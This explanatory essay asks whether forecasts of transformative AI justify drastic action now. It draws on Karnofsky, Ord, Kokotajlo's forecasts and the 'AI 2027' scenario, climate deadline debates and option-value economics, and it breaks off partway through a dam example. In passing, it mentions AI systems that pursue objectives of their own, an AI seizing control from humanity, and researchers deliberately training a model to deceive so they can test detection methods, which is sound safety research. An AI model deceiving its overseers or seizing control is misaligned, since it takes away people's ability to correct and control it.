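# Whether a forecast of radical change within a generation is a reason to act urgently

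## The belief and the argument built on it

Many people who follow artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to transform the world within a few decades, and some expect that within a few years. Some of them conclude that governments, companies and individuals should take drastic action at once. This recommendation does not follow from the forecast without further premises. "The world must change soon" can mean that the world is bound to change or that it ought to. The belief at issue here is that it is bound to change, and the question is what anyone should do if that is true, or likely enough to take seriously.

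### Karnofsky's forecast

The fullest statement of the belief is Holden Karnofsky's *"Most important century" series* (2021), eleven posts on his blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities backed by good evidence, and then the foundation Open Philanthropy. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he explained that he wrote the series partly because he and others were already making "really big decisions" based on this belief.

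Karnofsky argues that the change would come through economic growth. In the summary of his series, *The "most important century" blog post series*, he describes a loop that drove most of economic history, in which more resources fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas produced more resources. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off and extra resources began to make people richer instead of more numerous. AI that could do research would restore the loop, because a society could use its resources to build more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Karnofsky calls such AI PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. In standard growth models, fully automating innovation would send productivity to infinity this century, which in practice would mean growth up to physical limits.

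PASTA is one version of what the field calls transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who studies catastrophic risks, suggests some thresholds in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), among them AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress or left half of all people permanently unemployable. If the rate of progress doubled, the medicines and machines expected over the next twenty years would arrive in ten.

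Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Those three numbers sketch a timeline, which here means a person's probability distribution over the date of arrival and never a single year. Expectant parents deal with one already. The midwife names a due date, most babies arrive on some other day, and sensible parents pack the hospital bag weeks ahead. Read as a distribution, the 2021 forecast is less breathless than the title of the series. Half the probability falls after 2060, when a reader who was thirty in 2021 will be sixty-nine, and a third of it falls after 2100 or on "never". (Many forecasters have since moved earlier; Ord's median in 2026 was 2038.)

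The forecast relied mainly on a method called biological anchors, which compares the computation used in AI models with that performed by a human brain and estimates when training at that scale will become affordable. The roadmap to the series states that no expert consensus supports the result. There was no consensus against it either, because in 2021 no academic field was devoted to the question, though outside experts had reviewed most of the key reports. The forecast was therefore a considered judgement that rested on a good deal of guesswork, which justifies wide error bars but is a poor reason to ignore it.

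Karnofsky distinguishes two senses of "most important century" in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*. In the weaker sense, humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events during this century, and the people alive now have the best chance anyone will have to shape how that happens. In the stronger sense, whatever comes after humans as we know them fixes the values of a stable civilisation that fills the galaxy for billions of years. He roughly estimated that, if PASTA arrives this century, the weaker claim has at least a 50% chance of being true and the stronger one at least 25%. Multiplying these figures by his two-thirds probability that PASTA arrives by 2100 gives about one in three and one in six.

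He also explained that he chose the phrase mainly as a wake-up call about how high the stakes seem. That is a claim about the size of the stakes, and a century is long enough that someone could accept the whole thesis and still think the years that matter most are decades away.

### Five steps from the forecast to action

Spelled out, the argument from the belief to drastic action runs as follows.

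1. A large change is likely soon.
2. The stakes are high.
3. Present action can affect the outcome.
4. Acting later would be worse than acting now.
5. The proposed action is better than the alternatives, including waiting.

A forecast is evidence for the first step. It also bears on the fourth, though not in an obvious way. The other three need separate support.

Importance is how much is at stake, and the date of a predicted event can't settle that. Karnofsky thought it very unclear whether the transition he expected would be good or bad, and based the second step on the wide range of possible outcomes. Urgency is the value lost by acting later rather than now. Writing a will is important for anyone with young children, but a healthy forty-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting a week. A parking meter with two minutes left is urgent, but only a fine is at stake. People easily move from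 "this is enormous" to "this cannot wait" and skip the third and fourth steps.

The third step can fail even when the forecast is perfect. Astronomers predict eclipses to the second, but nobody can do anything about them. Karnofsky claimed that people living now could affect huge numbers of future people if they can make sense of the situation well enough to find helpful actions, and in *How to make the best of the most important century?* he called that condition a big "if". In a footnote to his post on the meaning of the phrase, he argues that the present has more influence than the past because the effects of past centuries' actions on the transition were chaotic and unpredictable, while people can better foresee the effects of actions taken closer to it. The point is reasonable, but it creates a problem for the case for urgency. If the effects of actions are easier to predict closer to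 the transition, then, other things equal, it is better to act in the last decade before it than three decades before.

The fourth step considers whether other things are in fact equal, and here the forecast matters. If a project is worth nothing unless it finishes before transformative AI arrives, the expected loss from a year's delay is the project's value multiplied by the probability that the AI arrives between the original finishing date and the postponed one. Karnofsky's figures imply a probability of at most 40% that it arrives between 2036 and 2060, an average of under two percentage points a year. On his timeline, delaying a project due to finish in that period by a year would therefore lose, on average, less than 2% of its full value. If a year of further thought would improve the project by 4%, the delay is worthwhile. If the same 40% were spread over only eight years, the average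 loss would rise to 5% a year, and the same improvement would no longer make up for the delay.

That sum leaves out every other reason not to wait. A law may be easy to pass this year and impossible next year, a field of research may need a decade to grow, and harm may already be accumulating. A forecast of when change will come includes none of these, so two people who assign the same probability to each date could disagree about all of them, and therefore about urgency, without either being mistaken about AI.

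People can agree on a forecast and still have good reason to act differently. Ord uses the example of a town beside a volcano that has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Two households there might both accept that figure, but one includes a bedridden grandmother and has no car, while the other is a couple in their twenties with a van. The first should probably move out now, while the second can reasonably pack, learn the road out and watch the volcano. Ord takes a similar view of careers in the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI with roughly human breadth of ability). He thinks people in a position to achieve something now should keep at it, but people with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should not give it up because AI might arrive first.

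The two households also show why the fifth step is harder to satisfy for some actions than for others. Packing is a preparation, which makes later action easier or better and leaves the main choice open, while selling the house is a commitment, which is hard or impossible to undo. Someone who is thinking of emigrating can renew a passport on very little evidence, since the most they can lose is the fee and an afternoon. Resigning from a job and selling a house require a much stronger case, partly because they give up the chance to decide later with more information. An argument for renewing the passport can therefore succeed where an argument for selling the house fails, even though both use the same forecast.

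So the phrase "we must act now" leaves a good deal unclear until someone names the act. People may cite the same probabilities to argue for funding more research or for shutting down an industry, but the case for shutting down an industry needs much more support at the fifth step.

### A call to vigilance

Karnofsky's *Call to Vigilance* (2021) is the last post in a series arguing that this could be the most important century in human history. Writers who want to draw attention to a neglected problem usually close with a call to action, but Karnofsky declines to make one. He reports "an odd mix of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance", and advises readers against rushing to "do something" and then moving on. He recommends that they take whatever actions are robustly good, meaning good across the different ways things might go, and otherwise put themselves in a better position to act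 when the time comes.

His reason is the fifth step, that he could not tell which actions help. People who accepted his forecast were recommending opposite things. Some wanted AI development to slow down, and others wanted a country or company they trusted to get there first. This reflected a disagreement about how hard it will be to build powerful AI systems that do not pursue objectives of their own. Karnofsky cites an informal survey, sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, which asked how likely such failures were to spoil humanity's prospects. Some respondents answered under 5%, others over 95%, and the rest gave answers across nearly the whole range in between. Few people had thought harder about the question. With that much spread, he wrote, it is often very hard to say whether a given action, such as founding a new AI laboratory, makes a good outcome more or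 less likely. He doubted that even a trillion dollars sent to the right place would solve the problem well enough for anyone to relax.

Most of what Karnofsky recommended is preparation in the sense above. He suggested that readers learn about AI and the relevant parts of policy and national security, move their careers towards relevant work when openings came up, and get to know others who shared their concern. He also asked them to fill in a form with their skills and interests so that someone could find them later. His short list of robustly good actions consisted of technical research on keeping AI systems aligned with human purposes, research on the open strategic questions, efforts to give governments better values and more thoughtful decision-makers, and spreading these ideas.

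The last of these looks less robust than the rest. Nobody can withdraw an idea once it is public, and Karnofsky himself expected that many people who came to see AI as momentous would want their own side to win. He hoped to spread concern for the dangers and for the good of the whole world, but an audience may accept that AI is momentous without sharing those concerns.

The obvious objection to vigilance is that a person can stay vigilant forever without doing anything. Karnofsky wrote of acting "when the time comes" but gave no test for knowing when it has. Ord explains why this matters in his Forethought essay, though he is writing about governments and not about Karnofsky. He argues that uncertainty over the arrival of transformative AI will very probably last until the events are under way, and that by then only knee-jerk responses will remain. Someone who waits for clarity has in effect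 chosen one of the bluntest options. Ord treats assuming whichever credible outcome one prefers as a separate mistake. The mayor of the volcano town would make it if he heard "20%" and carried on as though the volcano were certain not to erupt. In the 2026 interview, Ord lists treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual as one of the fourteen errors he meets most often.

This criticism is only half fair to the advice Karnofsky actually gave. He asked people to change careers, which demands much more than signing a petition, and he warned against quick gestures that let people feel they have done their part. But people shorten advice when they pass it on, and "stay vigilant" is easier to follow than "retrain". The advice does lack a test that would let a vigilant person, or anyone watching, tell patience from neglect.

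Karnofsky later criticised this part of the series himself. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview that the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025, he called the question of what to do the "lamest part" of what he had written, because he had no actions to offer and readers could only follow the news and wait for something to turn up. By then he could list 39 projects that he wanted to see happen, which made the fifth step easier. He attributed the change to stronger AI systems, and his explanation has little to do with dates. Earlier systems were too weak to be worth experimenting on, so most of the work was theory or persuasion and nobody could tell whether it was succeeding. With stronger systems, researchers could deliberately train a model to deceive and then check whether their methods caught it.

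This partly supports his caution in 2021. Someone who had spent the four years learning the field could take up one of those projects, while someone who had only read the news was hardly better placed than before. But Karnofsky was an interested party when he said this, because he worked at Anthropic, a leading AI company, and his wife's position as its co-founder and president gave him a large financial stake in its success. He considers his job there one of the ways to reduce the danger. Critics reply that the company's efforts to stay at the front of the field encourage the race towards more powerful AI, and may cancel out whatever its safety research achieves.

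## How a range of dates becomes a deadline

The argument for drastic action begins with a forecast, and a careful forecast gives a range of dates. People seldom repeat the full range, and by the time the forecast reaches a headline or a minister, it often includes only one year, which then starts to look like a deadline.

### One forecaster's curve

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting powerful AI early, publishes his full probability distribution for when an AI system will match the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Ord works through it in his Forethought essay. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely single year, but he gives only a 27% chance that such a system will exist by then. His median is 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance at either end, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

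The most likely year comes before the median because the curve has a long tail of later dates. Similarly, the most common length of a kitchen renovation may be eight weeks. Hardly any finish in four, but some take a year because a supplier goes bankrupt, so fewer than half are done by week eight.

Three people could each describe Kokotajlo's curve accurately and still seem to disagree. One could say there is a 10% chance of such a system within a year, another that it probably won't exist by 2028, and a third that it could take more than 25 years. Ord suspects that much of the public dispute between "short" and "long" timelines arises this way. People who are excited or frightened by AI talk about the next few years because so much would follow if it arrived then. More cautious people talk about the later years because those years hold more of the probability. Both reasons are valid on Ord's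 own distribution.

That distribution is wider still, with a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% interval that runs from three years to a hundred. He defends the width by arguing that anyone with a narrow forecast has to be almost sure that equally well-informed people with other dates are wrong, and that many of those people have wide distributions themselves. In 2023 Kokotajlo and two other forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, each estimated when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but their distributions overlapped a good deal, and since then Kokotajlo has moved his forecast later and Erdil has moved his earlier. Disagreement should count for less, though, where one side has a better forecasting record, and forecasters are beginning to build up such records on AI.

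Ord also divides Kokotajlo's curve by American presidential term. The present term, which ends in January 2029, gets 28% of the probability, the next 35%, the one after that 13%, and all later terms together 24%. By Kokotajlo's estimate, an official who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

These figures show what is wrong with the two habits Ord warns officials against: picking whichever credible date suits them, and waiting until the date is clear. A minister who would rather not deal with AI can cite the 24%, and one who wants a crash programme can cite the 28%. Either would be citing an expert's number but ignoring about three-quarters of the probability.

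Suppose the official waits, and January 2029 comes with no such system. If the official has learned nothing else in the meantime, the remaining 72% has to be scaled up to 100%. The chance for the next term rises from 35% to 49%, the term after that gets 18%, and later terms together get 33%. Statisticians call the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet, its hazard. The hazard per term has risen from 28% to 49% while the official waited, and the date is still uncertain. In practice officials would learn something from how fast AI had improved, but probably not enough to settle the date, since forecasters still disagree after several years of rapid progress.

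### The latest forecasts

Forecasts published in 2026 lie decades apart, partly because the forecasters answered different questions. The largest survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that since 2016 has polled researchers who publish in leading AI venues. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the fourth round, received 2,052 answers, and included 1,580 respondents in its analysis. They answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. The sample probably underrepresents staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts drew names from.

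The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a panel of experts and of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Lee (2026) sets out the panel's demanding definition of AGI in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, and the institute's June 2026 report, "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines", gives separate dates for the two groups. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. In July 2026, users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can post a forecast, expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and a fully general system four years later.

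People who build AI, or study it full time, tend to give earlier dates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead forecast a narrower milestone, an "automated coder", in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has moved his date for AGI earlier more than once, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), though news outlets disagree about which dates he gave before. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026).

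| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Earlier forecast | Latest forecast | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 (in 2016), 2059 (2022), 2047 (2023) | 2042 | Portfolio |
| AI researchers | Machines could take over every occupation | – | 2098 | Portfolio |
| Expert panel | AI outdoes a top-tenth professional in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | – | 2050 | Lee |
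| Superforecasters | The same | – | 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Metaculus users | The first "general AI system" | – | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| Kokotajlo | An AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software work | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Five to ten years away (December 2025) | 2028 or 2029 | Tom's Guide |

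The date has moved closer wherever the table has an earlier figure. In 2016 the surveyed researchers put machines that outdo people at every task 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 they put them 18 years away. But when AI Impacts asked them about tasks and about occupations, their dates were 56 years apart, even though a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap. Anyone who quotes "2042" as the experts' date leaves out much of what the survey found, including this gap.

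In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the results. About 22% said that AGI, defined as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at the level of a well-trained person, already existed. Another 24% expected it within two years, while just over half thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but the split fits Ord's comparison of AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see the cloud plainly from the valley and sensibly rope up before they reach it, but once they are in the mist they can't agree on when they entered. AGI may likewise have no clear moment of arrival that could serve as a deadline.

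### From a temperature limit to "12 years"

Climate policy has already given rise to deadline rhetoric, meaning public argument that presents an uncertain range of dates as a fixed date after which it is too late. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) begins its account with the United Nations climate convention of 1992, in which governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. That word was too vague to guide policy, so scientists and diplomats looked for a number. They considered greenhouse gas concentrations, ocean heat and sea level before settling on global average temperature. From the mid-1990s they increasingly treated 2°C of warming above pre-industrial levels as the limit, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 added 1.5°C as an alternative.

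The second step was to convert the temperature limit into an amount of carbon dioxide. Climate scientists found that peak warming rises almost linearly with the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. Any temperature limit therefore corresponds to a fixed total, and the carbon budget is the part of that total not yet emitted. Dividing the budget by yearly emissions gives the time it would last at that rate. For example, 400 billion tonnes would last ten years at 40 billion tonnes a year. Researchers also estimated a date more directly, by extending the observed warming trend until it crossed the limit.

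In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published a special report on 1.5°C of global warming. Warming would probably reach that level between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate, which was 12 to 34 years from publication. The central estimate was about 2040 (Asayama 2021, *Threshold, budget and deadline*). Within days the Guardian reported that the world had 12 years to limit a climate catastrophe. Activists and politicians took up the phrase, and the low end of the range became the deadline.

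The same report included a second 2030 date, which probably helped the phrase to stick. The IPCC found that holding warming to 1.5°C would require the world to cut its emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Asayama and colleagues trace "12 years" to the early end of the warming forecast, while Wagner and Samaras, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, trace it to the schedule of cuts. The forecast estimated when the world would reach 1.5°C if nothing changed, and the schedule set out what countries would have to do to avoid that, but neither meant that 2031 would be too late.

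Each step made the danger easier to grasp but hid more of the judgement behind it. Someone had to decide how much warming counts as dangerous, and a countdown clock on a website doesn't show that decision. The IPCC had tried to guard against this in its best-known diagram of climate risk. No sharp line separates moderate risk from high, so the diagram uses blurred bands of colour, but some people still read the blurs as thresholds.

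### The charges against climate deadlines

Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer who co-wrote the 2019 paper, has argued against deadlines for years, mainly because he thinks they imply a sudden threshold for disaster where none exists. In an interview with Grist (2025), he called the temperature limits arbitrary round numbers and said that climate risk builds up gradually, unlike the risk from an asteroid. By then the first calendar year above 1.5°C had passed, and new studies suggested that the long-term average was crossing 1.5°C too. Hulme feared that anyone who had treated that limit as the end would now feel it was too late to act. Giving up then would be a mistake, since every further cut in emissions still reduces the harm.

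This complaint is strong for the climate but applies less well to AI, because an AI system able to seize control from humanity would create a real point of no return. Such a point may exist for AI, but it is a mistake to claim to know when it would come.

A deadline can also narrow what people try to achieve. In *Climate Emergency Politics Is Dangerous* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019), Hulme observed that carbon emissions are only a proxy for global temperature, which is a proxy for regional weather, which is a proxy for how well people live. A government judged only on reaching net zero by a given date could succeed and still leave poor people worse off. Asayama gives the example of very poor countries that want to extract fossil fuels for their own development, even where the fuel is inefficient to produce. Under a tight carbon budget, the efficient choice is to leave that fuel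 in the ground, and fairness is no longer considered. Hulme would rather focus on the United Nations' 17 development goals, though 17 goals with 169 indicators may be too many to produce much action.

A politician who can't meet a deadline may try to borrow time by moving it, and Asayama and colleagues describe two ways to do so. One is to let the temperature go over the limit for a while and count the carbon budget from the date when it comes back down. The other is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. That would hold the temperature steady and postpone the deadline without cutting any emissions, but the carbon would still be in the air. Someone would later have to remove it on a huge scale or keep the geoengineering going indefinitely. Asayama and colleagues draw on psychological research into scarcity, which suggests that people short of time borrow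 more of it without properly considering the consequences.

Hulme worries most about emergency powers. In 2019 parliaments in Britain, France, Ireland and Canada declared climate emergencies. Governments have used emergencies to suspend ordinary politics and override constitutional rights, and it is hard to see how anyone would declare the climate emergency over before the carbon targets are met, decades from now. Asayama and colleagues add that others could use the language of emergency to justify geoengineering or authoritarian rule. Hulme was warning of a possible danger, and he conceded in the same essay that it was too soon to say what the declarations would do.

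Past climate deadlines lend support to the charge of lost credibility. In 2017 Christiana Figueres, who had overseen the Paris Agreement for the United Nations, and other well-known figures set out in the journal *Nature* what the world had to achieve by 2020. Three years later the legal scholar Jesse Reynolds checked the results in Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020). Electric cars were supposed to reach 15% of new sales but were at 2.6% in 2019. Climate finance was supposed to reach a trillion dollars a year, but the latest figure he could find was 546 billion. Reynolds judged that none of the specific targets was on course. Emissions did fall in 2020, as the *Nature* article had demanded, but because of the coronavirus. He compares the episode to older warnings, such as Al Gore's in 2006 that the world had ten years before a point of no return. When such a date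 passes, supporters may despair, opponents can easily use the failed deadline against the campaigners, and those who announce a new date appear to be moving the goalposts.

### The defence, and what experiments found

Wagner and Samaras accept most of the scientific criticism. They agree that "12 years" is far too precise and that the world will not end in 2030. They still defend a deadline of about a decade because equipment lasts so long. The average American car has been on the road for about 12 years, one sold in 2020 could still be running in 2040, and some coal plants from the 1950s still produce electricity. A country that wants clean cars on its roads in 2040 has to change the cars it sells long before then. Wagner and Samaras also think ten to twelve years is soon enough to focus people's attention while leaving time for large changes to take effect.

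Their best point is the one about equipment, and it holds even if nothing disastrous happens when the deadline passes. The deadline can work like a wedding date. The caterer, the band and the guests can all plan around it, and anyone can count backwards to find out when to send the invitations. People can use a date like this to decide when to start. Much of the trouble comes when campaigners present it as the point after which everything is lost.

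The critics make some concessions. Hulme said in the Grist interview that 1.5°C may have helped mobilise people at first. Asayama writes that the Green New Deal, a proposal by Democrats in the United States Congress, grew out of the urgency around "12 years" and then extended well beyond carbon to health care, housing and jobs. This example counts against the claim that deadlines always narrow people's aims.

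In one of several experiments on whether urgent wording changes minds, Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse randomly assigned more than 1,000 people to read an article with a climate deadline, an article that mentioned the deadline and refuted it, or nothing. According to the University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*, readers of the deadline article saw climate change as a greater threat than people who read nothing, gave more support to political action, and felt more able to do something about it. Kohl found no sign of the despair that critics had predicted. Readers of the refutation also felt more able to act, but they did not support political action more than people who read nothing. This is some evidence for deadlines, but it is weaker than it looks, because comparing each article with no article does not show that the deadline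 article was more effective than the refutation.

Dramatic terms for climate change work slightly worse than the plain one. In *Upping the ante?*, Feldman and Hart (2021) showed people news posts that used "climate emergency", "climate crisis" or "climate change". The choice of term made no difference to people's fear, hope, belief in collective action, support for policies or intended political action, the measures listed in Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021). "Emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible. A later study of 5,137 Americans, described in The Conversation's *If You Want Americans to Pay Attention to Climate Change* (2024), had a similar result. About 70% were concerned about "climate change", as Grist reported, compared with about 65% for a "climate crisis" or "emergency".

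A countdown attracts attention. In *Is that the time?* (King's College London, 2026), Ozlem Tetik and David Faro report that stating the time left ("within seven years") makes a threat feel closer than stating the date ("by 2030"), although the information is the same. Faro writes in London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change* that, in a test with about 20,000 readers of online news, a headline about drought drew 25% more engagement when it gave the time left. In another study, the same wording made people more likely to donate to protect an endangered species. Clicking and donating take little commitment, however. In *Emphasizing Urgency of Climate Change Is Insufficient to Increase Policy Support* (2021), Fesenfeld and Rinscheid studied 9,911 voters in Germany and the United States. People who felt more urgency were more willing to support cheap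 policies, but not expensive ones that would visibly change how they live. Presenting the timing differently did not raise support for policies.

A communicator who gives a range of dates should do so because the range is true, without expecting it to persuade anyone. Ballard and Lewandowsky proposed in 2015 that people would find a warning more convincing if it named a definite outcome, such as 2°C of warming, and left the date uncertain, as a timeline does. *Does ‘When’ really feel more certain than ‘If’?* reported two later attempts that failed to reproduce the effect.

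These studies don't settle the argument over credibility. They mostly measured what people thought or did soon after reading a few words, while the critics' strongest charge is about what people think in the year after the deadline, when the world has not ended.

### How the public read *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in 2025 by Kokotajlo and several colleagues, is a detailed story in which an AI company has its systems improve themselves and handles the result recklessly. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started. He also said that they chose to write a detailed story, though a vague one is more likely to come true, because detail gives readers something specific to think through, even if that particular course of events is unlikely.

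Kokotajlo's median then moved. By Ord's account, 2027 now illustrated how things might go if AI came early, and was no longer the year by which Kokotajlo thought it as likely as not to arrive. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours calls the story a modal forecast, meaning that it follows the most likely course, which comes before the median when the distribution is skewed toward later dates. These descriptions are compatible, but a title that gives only a year can't include any of them. Ord says that many media outlets reported the scenario as a sharp prediction, and that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. If 2027 goes by quietly, he expects some of the public to write off the scenario's authors, and perhaps everyone who shares their concerns.

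They might do so even if the story turns out to be quite accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the story's pace, which makes it one of the better forecasts he reviewed. At 80%, an event the story predicted for 30 months after publication would happen at 37.5 months. A forecaster would be pleased with that, but a newspaper reader would see a prediction that was more than seven months late. The story was too slow in some respects, since it had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

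Once a forecaster is publicly associated with one year, each revision is reported as a change to that year. In October, Voss (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had delayed his AGI forecast from 2027 to 2034, a revision he had made in January. In April, he and his colleagues moved their date for the automated coder more than a year earlier because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. In August, their organisation, the AI Futures Project, announced that its timelines had become slightly shorter again. An automated coder is less capable than AGI, so the dates aren't directly comparable. Still, anyone who relied on the October headline would have thought Kokotajlo's timelines were getting longer, when they had been getting shorter for most of the year.

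The investor Nathan Benaich went further in October 2026. His annual *State of AI Report* ends its list of nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Lee points out that this is the only one without a definition. Benaich normally grades his own predictions strictly, and he counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But nobody can grade this one, because he could already claim success by citing the 22% of researchers in the Cybernews poll who are convinced that AGI exists.

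### Whether incentives favour early dates

"12 years" was the early end of a range, and "2027" was earlier than its lead author's median estimate. In her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam", Jessica Taylor argued that incentives favour early dates in AI. This is plausible because a company that expects to build AGI in three years has a better story for investors than one that expects to need thirty, and a charity can raise money more easily for a danger that is close.

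According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. That does not show that he adjusts his dates for the same purpose. Prominent predictions have also done badly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned tally, listed five settled predictions in September, of which one had come true. The four failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

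The tally has only five cases, chosen for being loud. Counting missed deadlines also makes early predictions look worse than late ones, because a prediction for 2025 can fail by 2026, while a prediction for 2060 can't be shown to be too early until 2060. Any list of missed deadlines made today will therefore consist almost entirely of people who expected too much too soon. Finding those who expected too little requires looking for things that happened sooner than predicted.

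Todd compared forecasts with what happened over roughly the 18 months to October 2026 and found that many had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, and AI experts did so to a lesser degree. In August 2025, Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey expected AI to solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem around 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof.

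This record fits Taylor's claim about company leaders, but it doesn't support the idea that the whole field has inflated its forecasts. If incentives had pulled everyone's dates forward, most forecasters should have been too early, but most were too late. Incentives can still affect some people's judgement, and the effect should be clearest in those with the most to gain. In Todd's review, the leaders of AI companies were the only group that was generally too optimistic. He calls their error small and suggests that what they promised in six months tended to take between six and eighteen. Eighteen months is three times as long as promised, which matters to anyone who has to plan around the promise.

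Todd has an interest in the result too. He writes a newsletter about AGI, and in March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so a finding that progress beat expectations supports his main argument. But he published his own two wrong forecasts, and both predicted slower progress than occurred, even though he had reason to give early dates.

The forecasts also cover more than test scores and revenue. Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected that AI would have had no large effect on economic output or employment by now. So while a programmer or a mathematician has good reason to treat the published dates as too late, someone whose plans depend on when AI will transform the whole economy has less reason to.

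## When waiting is worth more than acting

A timeline gives the chance that a change will arrive by a certain date. Anyone deciding whether to act now also needs to know what they could learn by waiting and whether they could reverse the decision later. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in relation to forests, factories and the climate. They found that a step can be worth taking on today's evidence and still be worth postponing, because someone who waits can avoid it if they learn that it would be a mistake.

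### A forest that nobody can put back

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry made a similar one the same year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that a government could clear for farmland. The government knows roughly what the crops would earn but not what the forest is worth, because the forest may contain valuable genetic information that nobody has looked for yet.

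If the government clears the forest now, it can't reverse that decision later, because the old forest won't come back. If it keeps the forest for now, it can still clear it once it knows more. In the OECD's example, clearing the forest after waiting yields 140 whether the forest turns out to be valuable or ordinary, while keeping it yields 320 if it is valuable and 60 if it is ordinary. A government that waits can therefore keep a valuable forest and get 320, or clear an ordinary one and get 140. A government that had promised to keep the forest forever would also get 320 from a valuable forest, but only 60 from an ordinary one.

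Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares clearing the forest now with keeping it for good, and leaves out keeping it for now. Theodore Graham-Tomasi works through the algebra of Arrow and Fisher's model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (1985). Even if farmland looks better on average, the government should clear the forest at once only if this year's gain from clearing it is larger than

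(discount factor) × (chance that the forest proves valuable) × (forest's later value − farmland's later value).

One cost of clearing a forest is the average loss, in today's money, from having farmland when the government would rather have the forest back. Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy would generally restrict this kind of activity to some extent. They didn't need to assume that anyone dislikes risk, because even a government that cared only about the average result would have a reason to wait.

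According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if nothing can be learned in the meantime. The chapter also reports that few people have tried to measure option value in practice. A 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that the result depended far more on ordinary questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, people wanted a discount of over 75% of what they would pay in total for giving up a year in which they could have learned more, though only 158 people took part.

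### A dam that may have a crack

The same reasoning applies to protecting against a threat that may not be real. Suppose a town's engineers think there is a 30% chance that the dam above the town has a crack that will eventually make it collapse. A flood would cost the town 100 million. Reinforcing the dam would cost 20 million, and if the crack is real, even the reinforced dam would do 20 million of damage. The engineers could also survey the dam first and find out for certain.

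Reinforcing the dam now costs 26 million on average, which is 20 million for the work plus a 30% chance of losing another 20 million. Never reinforcing it costs 30 million on average. Reinforcing now therefore saves 4 million on average, and an adviser who compared only these two choices would recommend it.

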